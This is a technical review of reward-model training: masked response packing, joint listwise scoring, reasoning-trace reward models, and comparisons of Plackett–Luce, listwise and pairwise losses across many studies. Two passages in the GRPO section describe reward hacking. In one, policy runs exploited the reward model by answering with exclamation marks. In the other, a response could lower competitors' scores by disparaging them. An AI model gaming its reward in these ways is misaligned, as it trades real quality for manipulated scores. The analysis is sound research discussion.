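A reward model can process several responses in one sequence and still score each one independently. An attention mask determines which earlier tokens a language model can use to compute the hidden state at each token. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) puts the prompt first and the responses after it, with a mask that blocks each response from using the others. Position numbers restart for each response, as if it came directly after the prompt. The scores are identical to those from K separate sequences, but the network processes the prompt only once. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) used the same kind of mask for DPO.

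On three datasets of pairs, packing cut Cho's peak memory use by 20% to 36% and training time by 20% to 22% at the same batch size. The saving depends on the prompt being long. By Cho's formula, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and four responses of 250, attention takes 64% as much computation as with separate sequences. With a prompt of 250 tokens and responses of 1,000, it takes 2.9 times as much. The formula includes computation for the blocked parts of the mask, so software that skips those parts avoids the extra computation.

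Meta used a looser form of packing for its Llama 3 reward model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each ranking had two or three responses, because annotators sometimes edited the preferred response to improve it, and the edited version ranked first. Meta put the prompt and all its responses in one row, in random order. It calls this an approximation to scoring them in separate rows, and says that it improved training efficiency "without a loss in accuracy", but gives no figures. Meta mentions no mask between the responses. Cho's mask would make the scores exact, so the word "approximation" suggests that a later response's score could depend on earlier responses. If so, Meta's result is evidence that reading the responses together didn't reduce accuracy, but not that it improved accuracy.

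### Scoring every response in one pass

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a reward model in which the responses are meant to influence one another's scores. It judges answers to questions about text, images and videos. One training step works like this:

```
order = random order of the K responses
text  = prompt, then the responses in that order, with a separator between them
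H     = network(text)                                # one forward pass
r     = [head(H[last token of y]) for y in order]    # K scores
loss  = logsumexp(r) - r[position of the annotator's best response]
```

A special separator token marks where one response ends and the next begins. The model uses the ordinary causal attention mask, so each token can attend to everything before it, including earlier responses. A small two-layer network turns the hidden state at each response's last token into a score. Shuffling the responses discourages the model from favouring a position. The loss is the best-of-K choice loss that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019.

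If the responses appear in the order A, B, C, D, the designs differ as follows:

| Design | What C's score can depend on | Times the network processes the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sequences | Prompt, C | 4 |
| One sequence, responses masked from each other | Prompt, C | 1 |
| One sequence, causal mask | Prompt, A, B, C | 1 |

With a causal mask, a response's score can depend on the responses before it but not on those after it. Adding a fifth response at the end therefore leaves the first four scores, and the odds between any two of them, unchanged. Joint reading can violate IIA only when the new response comes before at least one of the two being compared.

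Yang, Ma and colleagues started from Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it for three epochs on 436,000 samples from ten datasets. Of these samples, 35.1% had more than two ranked responses. The reward model averaged 71.2% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 acting as a judge and 66.9% for the best open model in the comparison, which has 32 billion parameters. Its highest score, 92.4%, was on a benchmark from the MM-RLHF project, whose preference data was also in the reward model's training set. On a new test of choosing the best of four answers about images, it scored 62.5%, compared with 87.1% for GPT-5.

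To measure the effect of joint reading, the team trained joint and separate versions of two base models on a subset of 73,000 samples. The separate versions used the Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

| Benchmark | Molmo2, joint | Molmo2, separate | Qwen3-VL, joint | Qwen3-VL, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (pairs) | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench (pairs) | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
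| MM-RLHF RewardBench (pairs) | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| VideoRewardBench (pairs) | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR²Bench-Image (best of four) | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| MR²Bench-Video (best of four) | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| Average | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

Joint reading scored 7 to 11 points higher than separate scoring whenever there were four responses to choose from. With pairs, the result depended on the base model, and separate scoring was better on three of the four benchmarks for Qwen3-VL. The joint and separate models were also trained with different losses, so the joint design may not account for all of the gain. Training a separate-scoring model with the best-of-K loss would show how much each change contributed.

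The team also tried the Plackett–Luce loss in the joint Molmo2 model. Average accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 64.8% for the best-of-K loss. They take this as a sign that identifying the best response matters more than modelling the whole order, but the evidence is weak. The whole difference comes from VL-RewardBench, where accuracy fell from 62.1% to 55.9%, and the Plackett–Luce version did better on both video benchmarks. Changing the activation function in the small scoring network changed the average by at least as much.

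With four responses to a question about a video, joint scoring was up to 3.9 times faster than separate scoring and needed up to 4.0 times less computation. For images, it was about 2.0 times faster and needed 2.3 times less computation, because the responses made up more of the text. These savings come from processing the video or image only once. Masked packing also does this, so it can provide the speed without making the scores depend on one another.

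### When one response exposes an error in another

*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests joint reading more cleanly by keeping the judge fixed and changing only what it reads. Two large language models scored translations one at a time, then in groups of up to four. Across six test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 56.2% of pairs correctly when it scored translations separately and 70.1% when it scored them together. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 67.7%.

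One of their examples, a Chinese restaurant notice, shows why. The notice offers a discount written literally as "seven-five", meaning that customers pay 75% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 gave the translations "75% off" and "25% off" 10 out of 10 each when it read them separately. When it read them together, the conflict between the numbers stood out, and it gave "75% off" 1 and the correct translation, "25% off", 10.

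But part of the gain comes from breaking ties. When Gemini scored translations one at a time, it gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of them, depending on the dataset, and a tie counts as an error if human raters had a preference. A reward model that outputs a real number rarely produces ties. The team trained one with the Bradley–Terry loss, and also trained GRRM, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a comparison of the whole group before scoring it. Both learned from Gemini's joint judgements. On the five ordinary test sets, the Bradley–Terry model averaged 62.8% accuracy and GRRM averaged 62.5%. On a sixth set, full of idioms and slang, the Bradley–Terry model scored 58.8% and GRRM scored 73.9%. GRRM also reasons in writing, unlike the Bradley–Terry model, so the difference isn't due to joint reading alone.

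Models need training to judge larger groups well. Yang, Ma and colleagues had existing judges pick the best of four answers about images, either by comparing all six pairs or by reading all four at once. GPT-5's accuracy was 87.1% with pairs and 87.5% with all four at once, but that of R1-Reward, a reward model built to compare pairs, fell from 58.8% to 40.0%. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) accepts exactly two responses, to leave room for its reasoning, and needs extra procedures to rank more.

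### A reasoning trace before the scores

Judges such as GRRM write their scores as text, which makes the scores coarse and leaves no Plackett–Luce likelihood to train on. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentRM, which combines written reasoning with numerical scores. Its two networks start from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first reads the prompt and all k responses, writes criteria for judging them, evaluates each response and gives it a mark out of 10. The second reads all of this text and outputs a real-valued score for each response from the hidden state just before the written mark. Because these positions come after all the responses, every score can depend on every response, unlike in a single pass with a causal mask.

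For an input x, a ranking y and a reasoning trace z, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x)}\left[\log p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)\right],$$

where θ denotes the weights of the writer, φ those of the scorer, and $p_\varphi$ is the Plackett–Luce probability of the annotator's ranking. The writer produces eight traces for each prompt. The scorer's update is ordinary Plackett–Luce training, averaged over the traces. Sampling text has no gradient, so the writer learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the log-likelihood of the ranking as its reward.

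Suppose the running example had only two traces. After the first trace, the scorer gives A, B, C and D the scores 1, 2, 0 and −1, and the log-likelihood of the annotator's order is −1.92. After the second, it gives them 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the log-likelihood is −1.16. The average is −1.54, so training makes the first trace less likely, with a weight of −0.38, and the second more likely, with a weight of +0.38. A trace gets a higher reward if it helps the scorer separate the responses correctly, even if the marks written in it are wrong.

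Lee, Bai and colleagues trained LatentRM on 43,201 rankings of two to eight responses and compared it with three other reward models built from the same base model and data. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors and ignores style, and PPE Correctness uses problems that require reasoning. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
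| Each response scored alone, no reasoning | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Reasoning with scores written as text | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Reasoning with numerical scores, each network trained on its own objective | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 72.1 |

Most of the improvement over separate scoring comes from giving the scorer a reasoning trace about the whole group, which adds about six points on each benchmark. Training the two networks for a shared goal adds only 1.1 and 0.2 points, and each figure comes from a single training run. LatentRM did worse on held-out safety data from its training sources, where its rank correlation with the correct order was 0.85, compared with 0.93 for separate scoring.

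The team then used each reward model to train a language model. After a correction for length, an AI judge preferred the model trained with LatentRM to the one trained with separate scoring 58.5% of the time. It preferred the LatentRM model to the other two 51.5% and 52.0% of the time, but with about 1,000 prompts per comparison, chance could explain those two small margins. LatentRM is also slower than scoring in a single pass, because its traces can run to 8,192 tokens.

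### Scores that depend on the competition

A joint reward model is awkward to use when there is only one response to score. In *You Only Judge Once*, the loss depends only on differences between scores from the same sequence, and later scores can take earlier responses into account. The network could therefore rank every group perfectly while always giving the first response a score of 0, and every response scored alone would then get 0 too. Scores from different groups aren't comparable either, even for the same prompt, so a developer can't pick the best of 64 candidates by scoring them in groups of four and taking the highest score.

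*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Ranking Reward Model, which is constrained by its fixed group size. The model reads exactly four responses and predicts one of 24 classes, each representing a possible order. To choose the best of two responses, the team repeats each one, and to choose the best of sixteen, they run a knockout in groups of four. During reinforcement learning, they split eight responses into two groups. The winner of each group gets the same initial rank, even if one winner is worse than every response in the other group.

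Scores still depend on the order of the responses even when training shuffles them, because a causal mask gives each position different information. Averaging each response's scores over several orders reduces this effect, but scoring four responses in four orders takes four passes, which uses up most of the saving in computation.

Joint scores suit group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, because GRPO doesn't compare scores between prompts. Yang, Ma and colleagues used it to train Molmo2 with four responses per prompt. Molmo2's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with the joint reward model and to 55.8% with separate scoring. Two of the four runs with separate scoring learned to exploit the reward model,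 and one of them ended up answering everything with exclamation marks. However, both of these runs and a third separate-scoring run used a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model than the joint run did (0.02 instead of 0.05), which makes such exploitation more likely.

Joint scoring also changes what GRPO optimises. With separate scoring, a response doesn't affect the scores of the others in its group, so subtracting their average only reduces noise. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that when rewards depend on the group, the expected update favours responses that lower the others' rewards. In a group of four, lowering the others' total reward by three points counts as much as raising the response's own reward by one. Their experiments use rewards for diversity and for matching a target distribution. Their proof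 assumes that order within the group doesn't matter, which holds on average for a joint reward model if the developer shuffles the responses.

Developers want some of this competition, because a better response should make a worse one look worse. But a response might also lower the other responses' scores by claiming that all other answers are wrong. If such claims do lower the other scores, GRPO will reinforce them. When the reward model scores each response separately, the text of one response cannot change another's score.

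## Measured gains over pairwise training

Experiments have not found a consistent advantage for the Plackett–Luce loss over the split-pairs loss when both are used to train on the same kind of rankings. Some studies report large gains from listwise training, but they changed something besides the loss, usually the number of responses, the detail of the labels or the amount of training. A fair test of a loss keeps the prompts, responses, labels and computation the same. Few studies do all of this, and the text studies that come closest train the language model directly instead of a separate reward model.

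### Starling

The best-known reward model trained on whole rankings is Starling, from November 2023. *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* describes the 7-billion-parameter version, which Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained from Llama 2 7B Chat with the Plackett–Luce likelihood that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had analysed earlier that year. A 34-billion-parameter version followed.

The training dataset, Nectar, has about 183,000 prompts, each with seven responses ranked by GPT-4. Splitting every ranking would give 3.8 million pairs. If the responses were equally good and GPT-4 ranked as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, the rankings would be as informative as about 1.61 million independent comparisons with the Plackett–Luce loss and 1.44 million with split pairs. Training on split pairs would require about 22,000 more prompts to make up the difference.

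The model card does not describe a reward model trained on Nectar's pairs for comparison. Starling therefore shows that the Plackett–Luce loss works on a large dataset, but not that it works better than training on the same rankings split into pairs. According to the card, the model probably shares GPT-4's biases, including those toward longer responses and certain formats. Changing the loss would not remove these biases, because both losses fit the same rankings.

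### Scoring explanations

Bailleux and colleagues compared several losses for their reward models, which score explanations, using five candidate explanations per question. People wrote the best candidate, and templates produced the other four, which range from a correct but less specific explanation to irrelevant nonsense. Each candidate's label is a number drawn at random from the range for its quality level, with small adjustments for features such as length. The ranges overlap, so a worse explanation sometimes gets a higher label than a better one.

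The table shows results for DeBERTa-v3, a 184-million-parameter language model. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores divided by that of the labels. The last column gives the number of PPO steps a language model took to converge when trained on these scores.

| Loss | NDCG over five candidates | Rank correlation | Spread ratio | PPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the labels | 0.789 | 0.512 | 0.089 | Did not converge |
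| RankNet | 0.856 | 0.682 | 0.341 | 1,800 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.874 | 0.721 | 0.523 | 1,400 |
| ListNet | 0.912 | 0.798 | 0.847 | 1,000 |

The study's main comparison lists a higher NDCG for ListNet, 0.996, and attributes all its results to another model, RoBERTa. But its figures for regression, RankNet and ApproxNDCG are identical to the DeBERTa figures, and a separate table lists 0.891 for RoBERTa with ListNet. When both methods use DeBERTa, ListNet's lead over RankNet is therefore 0.056, not 0.140.

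ListNet also had more information, because it learned from the numerical labels while RankNet learned only which of two candidates had the higher label. A ListNet model that fits its labels perfectly has a spread ratio of 1 by construction, but RankNet's loss does not require scores to match the labels' scale. The ratio therefore partly measures whether a loss trains the model to reproduce that scale.

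The larger scale of the rewards could also explain some of the faster PPO training. The penalty for drifting from the original model had a fixed strength of 0.1, so rewards with 2.5 times the spread have the same effect as a penalty 2.5 times weaker. Rescaling all the rewards to the same variance, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, would separate this effect from any improvement in the ranking.

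The PPO experiments trained GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters. Training on ListNet rewards gave explanations with an average quality of 4.1 out of 5 and an error rate of 9%. The figures were 3.2 and 18% with a reward model trained on binary preferences, and 2.9 and 34% with one trained by regression. Bailleux and colleagues give no quality score for the language model trained on RankNet's rewards, which would be the closest pairwise comparison.

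Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. RankNet's scores span only 0.43 points, which implies a loss of at least 0.50 per pair, but its reported training loss is 0.11. ListNet's reported loss is 0.13, but the study's formula gives a minimum of about 1.57 for typical labels. The scores or losses must be on some other scale. The task was also easy for larger models, probably because the templates are simple to recognise. All four models with 2.7 billion parameters or more ordered the candidates perfectly with ListNet.

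Regression sometimes does better than this. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) collects earlier comparisons of regression and pairwise training and finds no consistent winner. Pairwise training did better in studies of mathematical reasoning and speech quality. On Atari games, neither was consistently better, and in one set of ranking experiments the better method depended on the function used to compare items.

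### Building a ranking from pairwise judgements

An annotator can also build a long ranking from a series of pairwise judgements. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) did this for simulated robot arms in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Offline reinforcement learning trains on recorded behaviour, with no new attempts at the task. In their method, LiRE, an annotator places short clips of a robot's behaviour in a ranked list by binary search. The annotator compares each new clip with one near the middle of the list, then with one in the upper or lower half, and so on until its place is clear.

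In LiRE's main experiments, each list used up to 100 judgements. The lists yielded about 11 pairs per judgement, because most pairs follow from others by transitivity. But LiRE's data were less varied, with about 0.47 distinct clips per judgement, compared with 2 for independent pairs.

Despite its name, LiRE normally trains with a pairwise loss on the pairs from each list. The comparison below therefore shows the benefit of ranked data, not of a listwise loss. Both columns use 500 judgements, and the figures are success rates averaged over eight tasks.

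| Reward model and training length | Independent pairs | Pairs from ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 300 epochs | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Linear version, 300 epochs | 53.7% | 74.8% |
| Bradley–Terry, 5,000 epochs | 56.7% | 74.6% |

In the linear version, the network outputs the Bradley–Terry strength p directly, and the robot trains on p instead of its logarithm, which widens the differences between good clips. The linear version accounts for much of LiRE's main reported lead, since most of the competing methods used the ordinary version. But ranked lists also improved results by 18 points with the ordinary version after longer training.

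In these experiments, the judgements came from a program that knew the true reward. It labelled close pairs as ties and otherwise made no mistakes, so every inferred pair was correct. Human judgements contain errors, and one error in a ranking can make many inferred pairs wrong. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of errors by reversing up to 30% of the judgements, and LiRE's success rate fell less than that of independent pairs. They also ran a small human test in which one of the researchers made 200 judgements per method on a single task. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry version, ranked lists raised the success rate from 38% to 78%.

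Longer lists also raised success rates. With 500 judgements in total, the success rate on a button-pressing task was 37% for independent pairs, 67% for five lists and 78% for one long list. On a lever-pulling task, the rates were 70%, 96% and 99%.

The study did test a listwise loss on the same ranked lists. It was a form of ListNet that sampled ten clips for each update and turned their ranks into evenly spaced labels. It did worse than the pairwise loss on average:

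| Judgements | Pairwise loss | ListNet-style loss |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 70.1% |

At 500 judgements, almost all of the gap came from one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where success was 79% with the pairwise loss and 18% with the listwise loss. Without that task, the averages are 74.2% and 74.0%. At 1,000 judgements, the pairwise loss still leads by 6 points with that task excluded. The evenly spaced labels may be part of the reason, because ListNet copies the gaps between labels, and the true gaps between neighbouring clips vary.

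### Plackett–Luce against split pairs

The closest thing to a controlled test on reward models also comes from robotics. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained reward models on rankings of three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm. The vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the images by how close the arm was to finishing its task. The arm learned from the reward model while the reward model was still training.

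For each K, the team trained one set of reward models with the Plackett–Luce loss and another with split pairs. Both used four rankings per round and drew images in the same way. A third set used four single pairs per round. The figures are final success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Training signal | Drawer | Door | Button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, K = 3 | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 |
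| Split pairs, K = 3 | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 |
| Plackett–Luce, K = 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 |
| Split pairs, K = 4 | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
| Plackett–Luce, K = 5 | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 |
| Split pairs, K = 5 | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 |
| Single pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 |
| True reward | 86 | 100 | 88 | 91 |

Split pairs did better in six of the nine matched comparisons and by 1.7 points on average. The largest difference favored Plackett–Luce, which reached 26% on the button task with K = 5, compared with 7% for split pairs. That difference had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.405 afterwards, so it could easily be chance, although Katkuri and colleagues present it as evidence for keeping the whole ranking.

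The test was too small to rule out a useful difference. The average standard error for one configuration was 11 points, so the test would often miss even a 20-point gap. The rankings also differed, because each robot arm generated its own images as it learned.

Rankings gave little or no benefit over single pairs, although a ranking of four equally good images would contain nearly four times as much information as a pair. The runs with the true reward succeeded far more often on two of the tasks, which suggests that the main limit was how well GPT-5.6 Luna could judge progress from still images. If it made consistent mistakes, more comparisons of the same kind would not correct them.

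With one ranking of three images per round instead of four, Plackett–Luce reached 49% on the drawer task and split pairs reached 55%. Results varied widely between runs, and each loss failed completely in at least one of the five runs.

The joint reward model in *You Only Judge Once* did no better on average with a Plackett–Luce loss than with a best-of-K loss. *RewardAnything* (2025) reports that converting listwise training data into pairs lowered its model's accuracy to 73%. That model writes out its judgements and is trained by reinforcement learning, so the conversion changed its training examples but did not replace a Plackett–Luce loss with a Bradley–Terry one.

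### Training the language model directly

The Plackett–Luce form of DPO is the usual Plackett–Luce loss with DPO's score, β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], in place of the reward. The corresponding reward also contains a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels because it is the same for every response. The original DPO paper gave the Plackett–Luce form in 2023 but did not test it. Preference ranking optimization (PRO) later used the same likelihood with a different score. In their LiPO experiments, Liu and colleagues treated PRO and Plackett–Luce DPO as one method, with DPO's score. Their results therefore apply more to the shared likelihood than to PRO as its developers designed it.

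Liu and colleagues trained T5-large, a 770-million-parameter language model, on lists of eight responses. An 11-billion-parameter model supplied the labels. The table shows how often PaLM 2, a separate Google model, preferred the trained model's responses to the reference responses, with 95% confidence intervals of about one point either way:

| Loss on the same eight responses | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue |
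|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| ListNet-style softmax | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| LambdaLoss | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The Plackett–Luce loss did no better than training on all pairs. LambdaLoss beat all pairs by 1.2 and 3.1 points, but it also used the numerical labels, which the other two methods ignored. The ListNet-style loss used the labels too and did far worse than both Plackett–Luce and all pairs, so graded labels alone don't guarantee a gain. Bailleux and colleagues, however, had found ListNet the best of their losses. Liu and colleagues argue that ListNet suits lists with a few clearly relevant items, whereas most responses sampled from a language model are plausible.

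With an 11-billion-parameter language model, LambdaLoss outperformed training on all pairs by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue. Human raters compared the outputs of the smaller models. For summaries, they chose LambdaLoss 40% of the time, all pairs 19% and Plackett–Luce 16%, with ties making up the rest. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

Liu and colleagues also trained on human rankings, using 2,600 prompts from OpenAssistant with three responses each. The win rates were 25.5% for training on all pairs, 23.5% for Plackett–Luce and 27.1% for LambdaLoss. The test set had only 155 prompts, so LambdaLoss's lead over training on all pairs is two or three prompts.

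### Permutative Preference Alignment

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, the published version of *Ordinal Preference Optimization*. Its main method, now called PPA, uses the NeuralNDCG loss. Although the title refers to human judgments, a reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the training responses. Each prompt had eight responses: the two highest-scoring, the two lowest-scoring, and four chosen at random from the rest.

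The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, averaged over four tests:

| Loss | Responses used | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 2 | 57.1% | 67.4% |
| Best against each of the rest | 8 | 58.1% | 79.2% |
| All pairs | 8 | 58.7% | 78.3% |
| Plackett–Luce | 8 | 58.2% | 79.4% |
| LambdaRank | 8 | 58.8% | 80.7% |
| PPA | 8 | 60.2% | 80.8% |

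The largest gain by far was 11 points, which came from training Mistral-7B on all pairs instead of one pair per prompt. The loss for each pair was the same, but the all-pairs model trained on four times as many responses and for 12.6 hours instead of 3.5, so the gain combines the effects of more data and more computation. Seven pairs per prompt worked about as well as all 28, so Zhao and colleagues concluded that the number of responses matters more than the number of comparisons.

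With all eight responses, switching from all pairs to Plackett–Luce lowered the average by 0.4 points for the smaller model and raised it by 1.1 for the larger one. PPA beat all pairs by 1.5 and 2.6 points, respectively. In the detailed Mistral results, however, another pairwise loss, RankNet, beat PPA according to two of three judges. Its win rates were 85.6%, 84.2% and 86.9%, compared with 85.0%, 83.1% and 87.5% for PPA.

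The results for a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, were also mixed. PPA beat the all-pairs method by 1.2 to 1.7 points on the three tests in the main text. On Arena-Hard, a fourth test reported in the appendix, the all-pairs method won 61.6% of the time, PPA 60.2% and Plackett–Luce 55.2%.

Some of PPA's lead may come from longer answers. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, the average length was 1,120 for PPA, 1,054 for all pairs and 1,041 for Plackett–Luce. One of the four tests used ArmoRM, the model that had labelled the training data. In a human evaluation, people preferred PPA to DPO in 55% of comparisons and to LambdaLoss in 54%. The 300 comparisons were divided among three match-ups, so neither result is distinguishable from an even split.

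The case for optimising NDCG itself is weaker than these win rates suggest, because PPA's results got worse as its smooth approximation came closer to NDCG. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the flat stretches and sudden jumps in NDCG, and to training lists that contain several good responses with similar labels. Replacing NDCG's exponential gain with the plain label made little difference.

### The effect of list length

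Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of responses for Qwen2-0.5B. They always kept the best and the worst, and drew any others at random. These are win rates according to one automated judge:

| Responses per prompt | All pairs | Plackett–Luce | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| 4 | 63.3% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| 6 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 63.8% | 63.0% | 64.3% |

With two responses, the all-pairs and Plackett–Luce losses are identical, so the 0.6-point difference between them in the first row comes from something other than the objective, such as randomness or numerical error. This difference is a rough guide to how large a gap must be to be meaningful. At four, six and eight responses, the two losses differ by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 points.

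Going from two responses to four added about three points for both losses. Going from four to eight added almost nothing, although a ranking of eight contains nearly three times as much information as a ranking of four if the responses are equally good. One reason may be that the labels came from a reward model, which always gives the same response the same score. Long rankings help average out an annotator's random errors, but these labels had none.

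In the LiPO experiments on Reddit summaries, most losses also benefited from lists of more than two responses. Only LambdaLoss kept improving reliably as lists grew to eight.

Listwise training has also been used for image generators. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) argues that a pairwise loss sets no finite target, because it keeps falling as the gap between two images grows, and that one unlucky comparison can push a good image down. Its loss gives each image a finite target based on how its reward score compares with the rest of the set. This finite target comes from the numerical scores, not from treating the images as a list, because the Plackett–Luce loss on a single ranking also keeps falling as the gaps grow. The method trains the image generator itself, so the paper doesn't show which loss is best for an image reward model.

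### What carries over to a separate reward model

DPO computes a response's score from the probability the language model assigns to it, so changing the score means changing that probability. With β = 0.05, the value used in the LiPO experiments, widening the gap between two responses' scores by one point changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. A loss that requires large gaps may therefore damage the language model's writing. The same gaps might be harmless in a separate reward model, whose scores can change without affecting what any language model writes.

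The losses also distribute this pressure differently. DPO starts with π equal to π₀, so every score is initially zero. For eight responses, the first Plackett–Luce update puts 65% of its total downward push on the worst response, compared with 44% when the ranking is split into pairs. In a reward model, this only lowers the score of a bad response, but in a language model it makes the text of that response less likely, which can also affect other text that shares its wording.

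The two kinds of study also measure different things. LiPO and PPA were judged by the quality of newly written responses, which depends on β, the training length and the starting model. A reward model has to rank responses it did not write. A loss could improve the quality of new responses without improving ranking, or the reverse.

The small difference between Plackett–Luce and split pairs is the result most likely to carry over, since the robotics experiments also found no reliable difference. The advantage of LambdaLoss and PPA is less certain to carry over, because both distort or discard the gaps between scores.

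### The gains beside the theory

The table compares each listwise or ranked method with its nearest pairwise alternative. Gains are in percentage points unless marked otherwise, and semicolons separate results from different datasets, models or data sizes.

| Study and comparison | K | Source of labels | What was held fixed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Starling | 7 | GPT-4 | No pairwise version described | Not measured |
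| Bailleux and colleagues, ListNet over RankNet | 5 | Quality levels set by design | Responses, but not the detail of the labels | 0.056 NDCG |
| Choi and colleagues, ranked lists over independent pairs, linear version | Long lists | Simulated | Number of judgements | 21.2 |
| Choi and colleagues, ListNet-style over pairwise loss | 10 per update | Simulated | Method of building lists, number of judgements | −7.8; −12.8 |
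| Katkuri and colleagues, Plackett–Luce over split pairs | 3–5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | K, number of queries, sampling | −1.7 on average |
| Liu and colleagues, Plackett–Luce over all pairs | 8 | 11B model | Responses and labels | 0.0; −1.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, LambdaLoss over all pairs | 8 | 11B model | Responses, but not the detail of the labels | 1.2; 3.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, Plackett–Luce over all pairs | 3 | People | Responses and labels | −1.9 |
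| Zhao and colleagues, Plackett–Luce over all pairs | 8 | ArmoRM | Responses and labels, similar training time | −0.4; 1.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, PPA over all pairs | 8 | ArmoRM | Responses, similar training time | 1.5; 2.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, all pairs over one pair | 8 and 2 | ArmoRM | Prompts only | 1.6; 10.9 |

In theory, the split-pairs loss wastes 6% of the information in a ranking of four and about 12% in a ranking of nine. Switching to Plackett–Luce should therefore help about as much as collecting 6% to 14% more rankings. Choi and colleagues found that doubling the number of judgements from 500 to 1,000 raised LiRE's success rate by 8.1 points. If every doubling adds the same amount, 6% more data would add roughly 0.7 points and 14% more would add roughly 1.6.

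Gains of this size would be hard to detect in any of these experiments. They are close to the 0.6-point difference between two runs of the same loss in Zhao and colleagues' study, and to the one-point margins in Liu and colleagues' study. Katkuri and colleagues' results vary so much that reliably detecting a 1.6-point advantage would take about 4,000 runs per loss. The null results are therefore compatible with either the predicted advantage or no advantage.

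Testing accuracy on held-out human rankings would take far fewer resources. If two reward models scored the same 10,000 new pairs with about 70% accuracy, the standard error for each would be below half a percentage point. Each loss would still need several training runs to separate its effect from random variation between runs.
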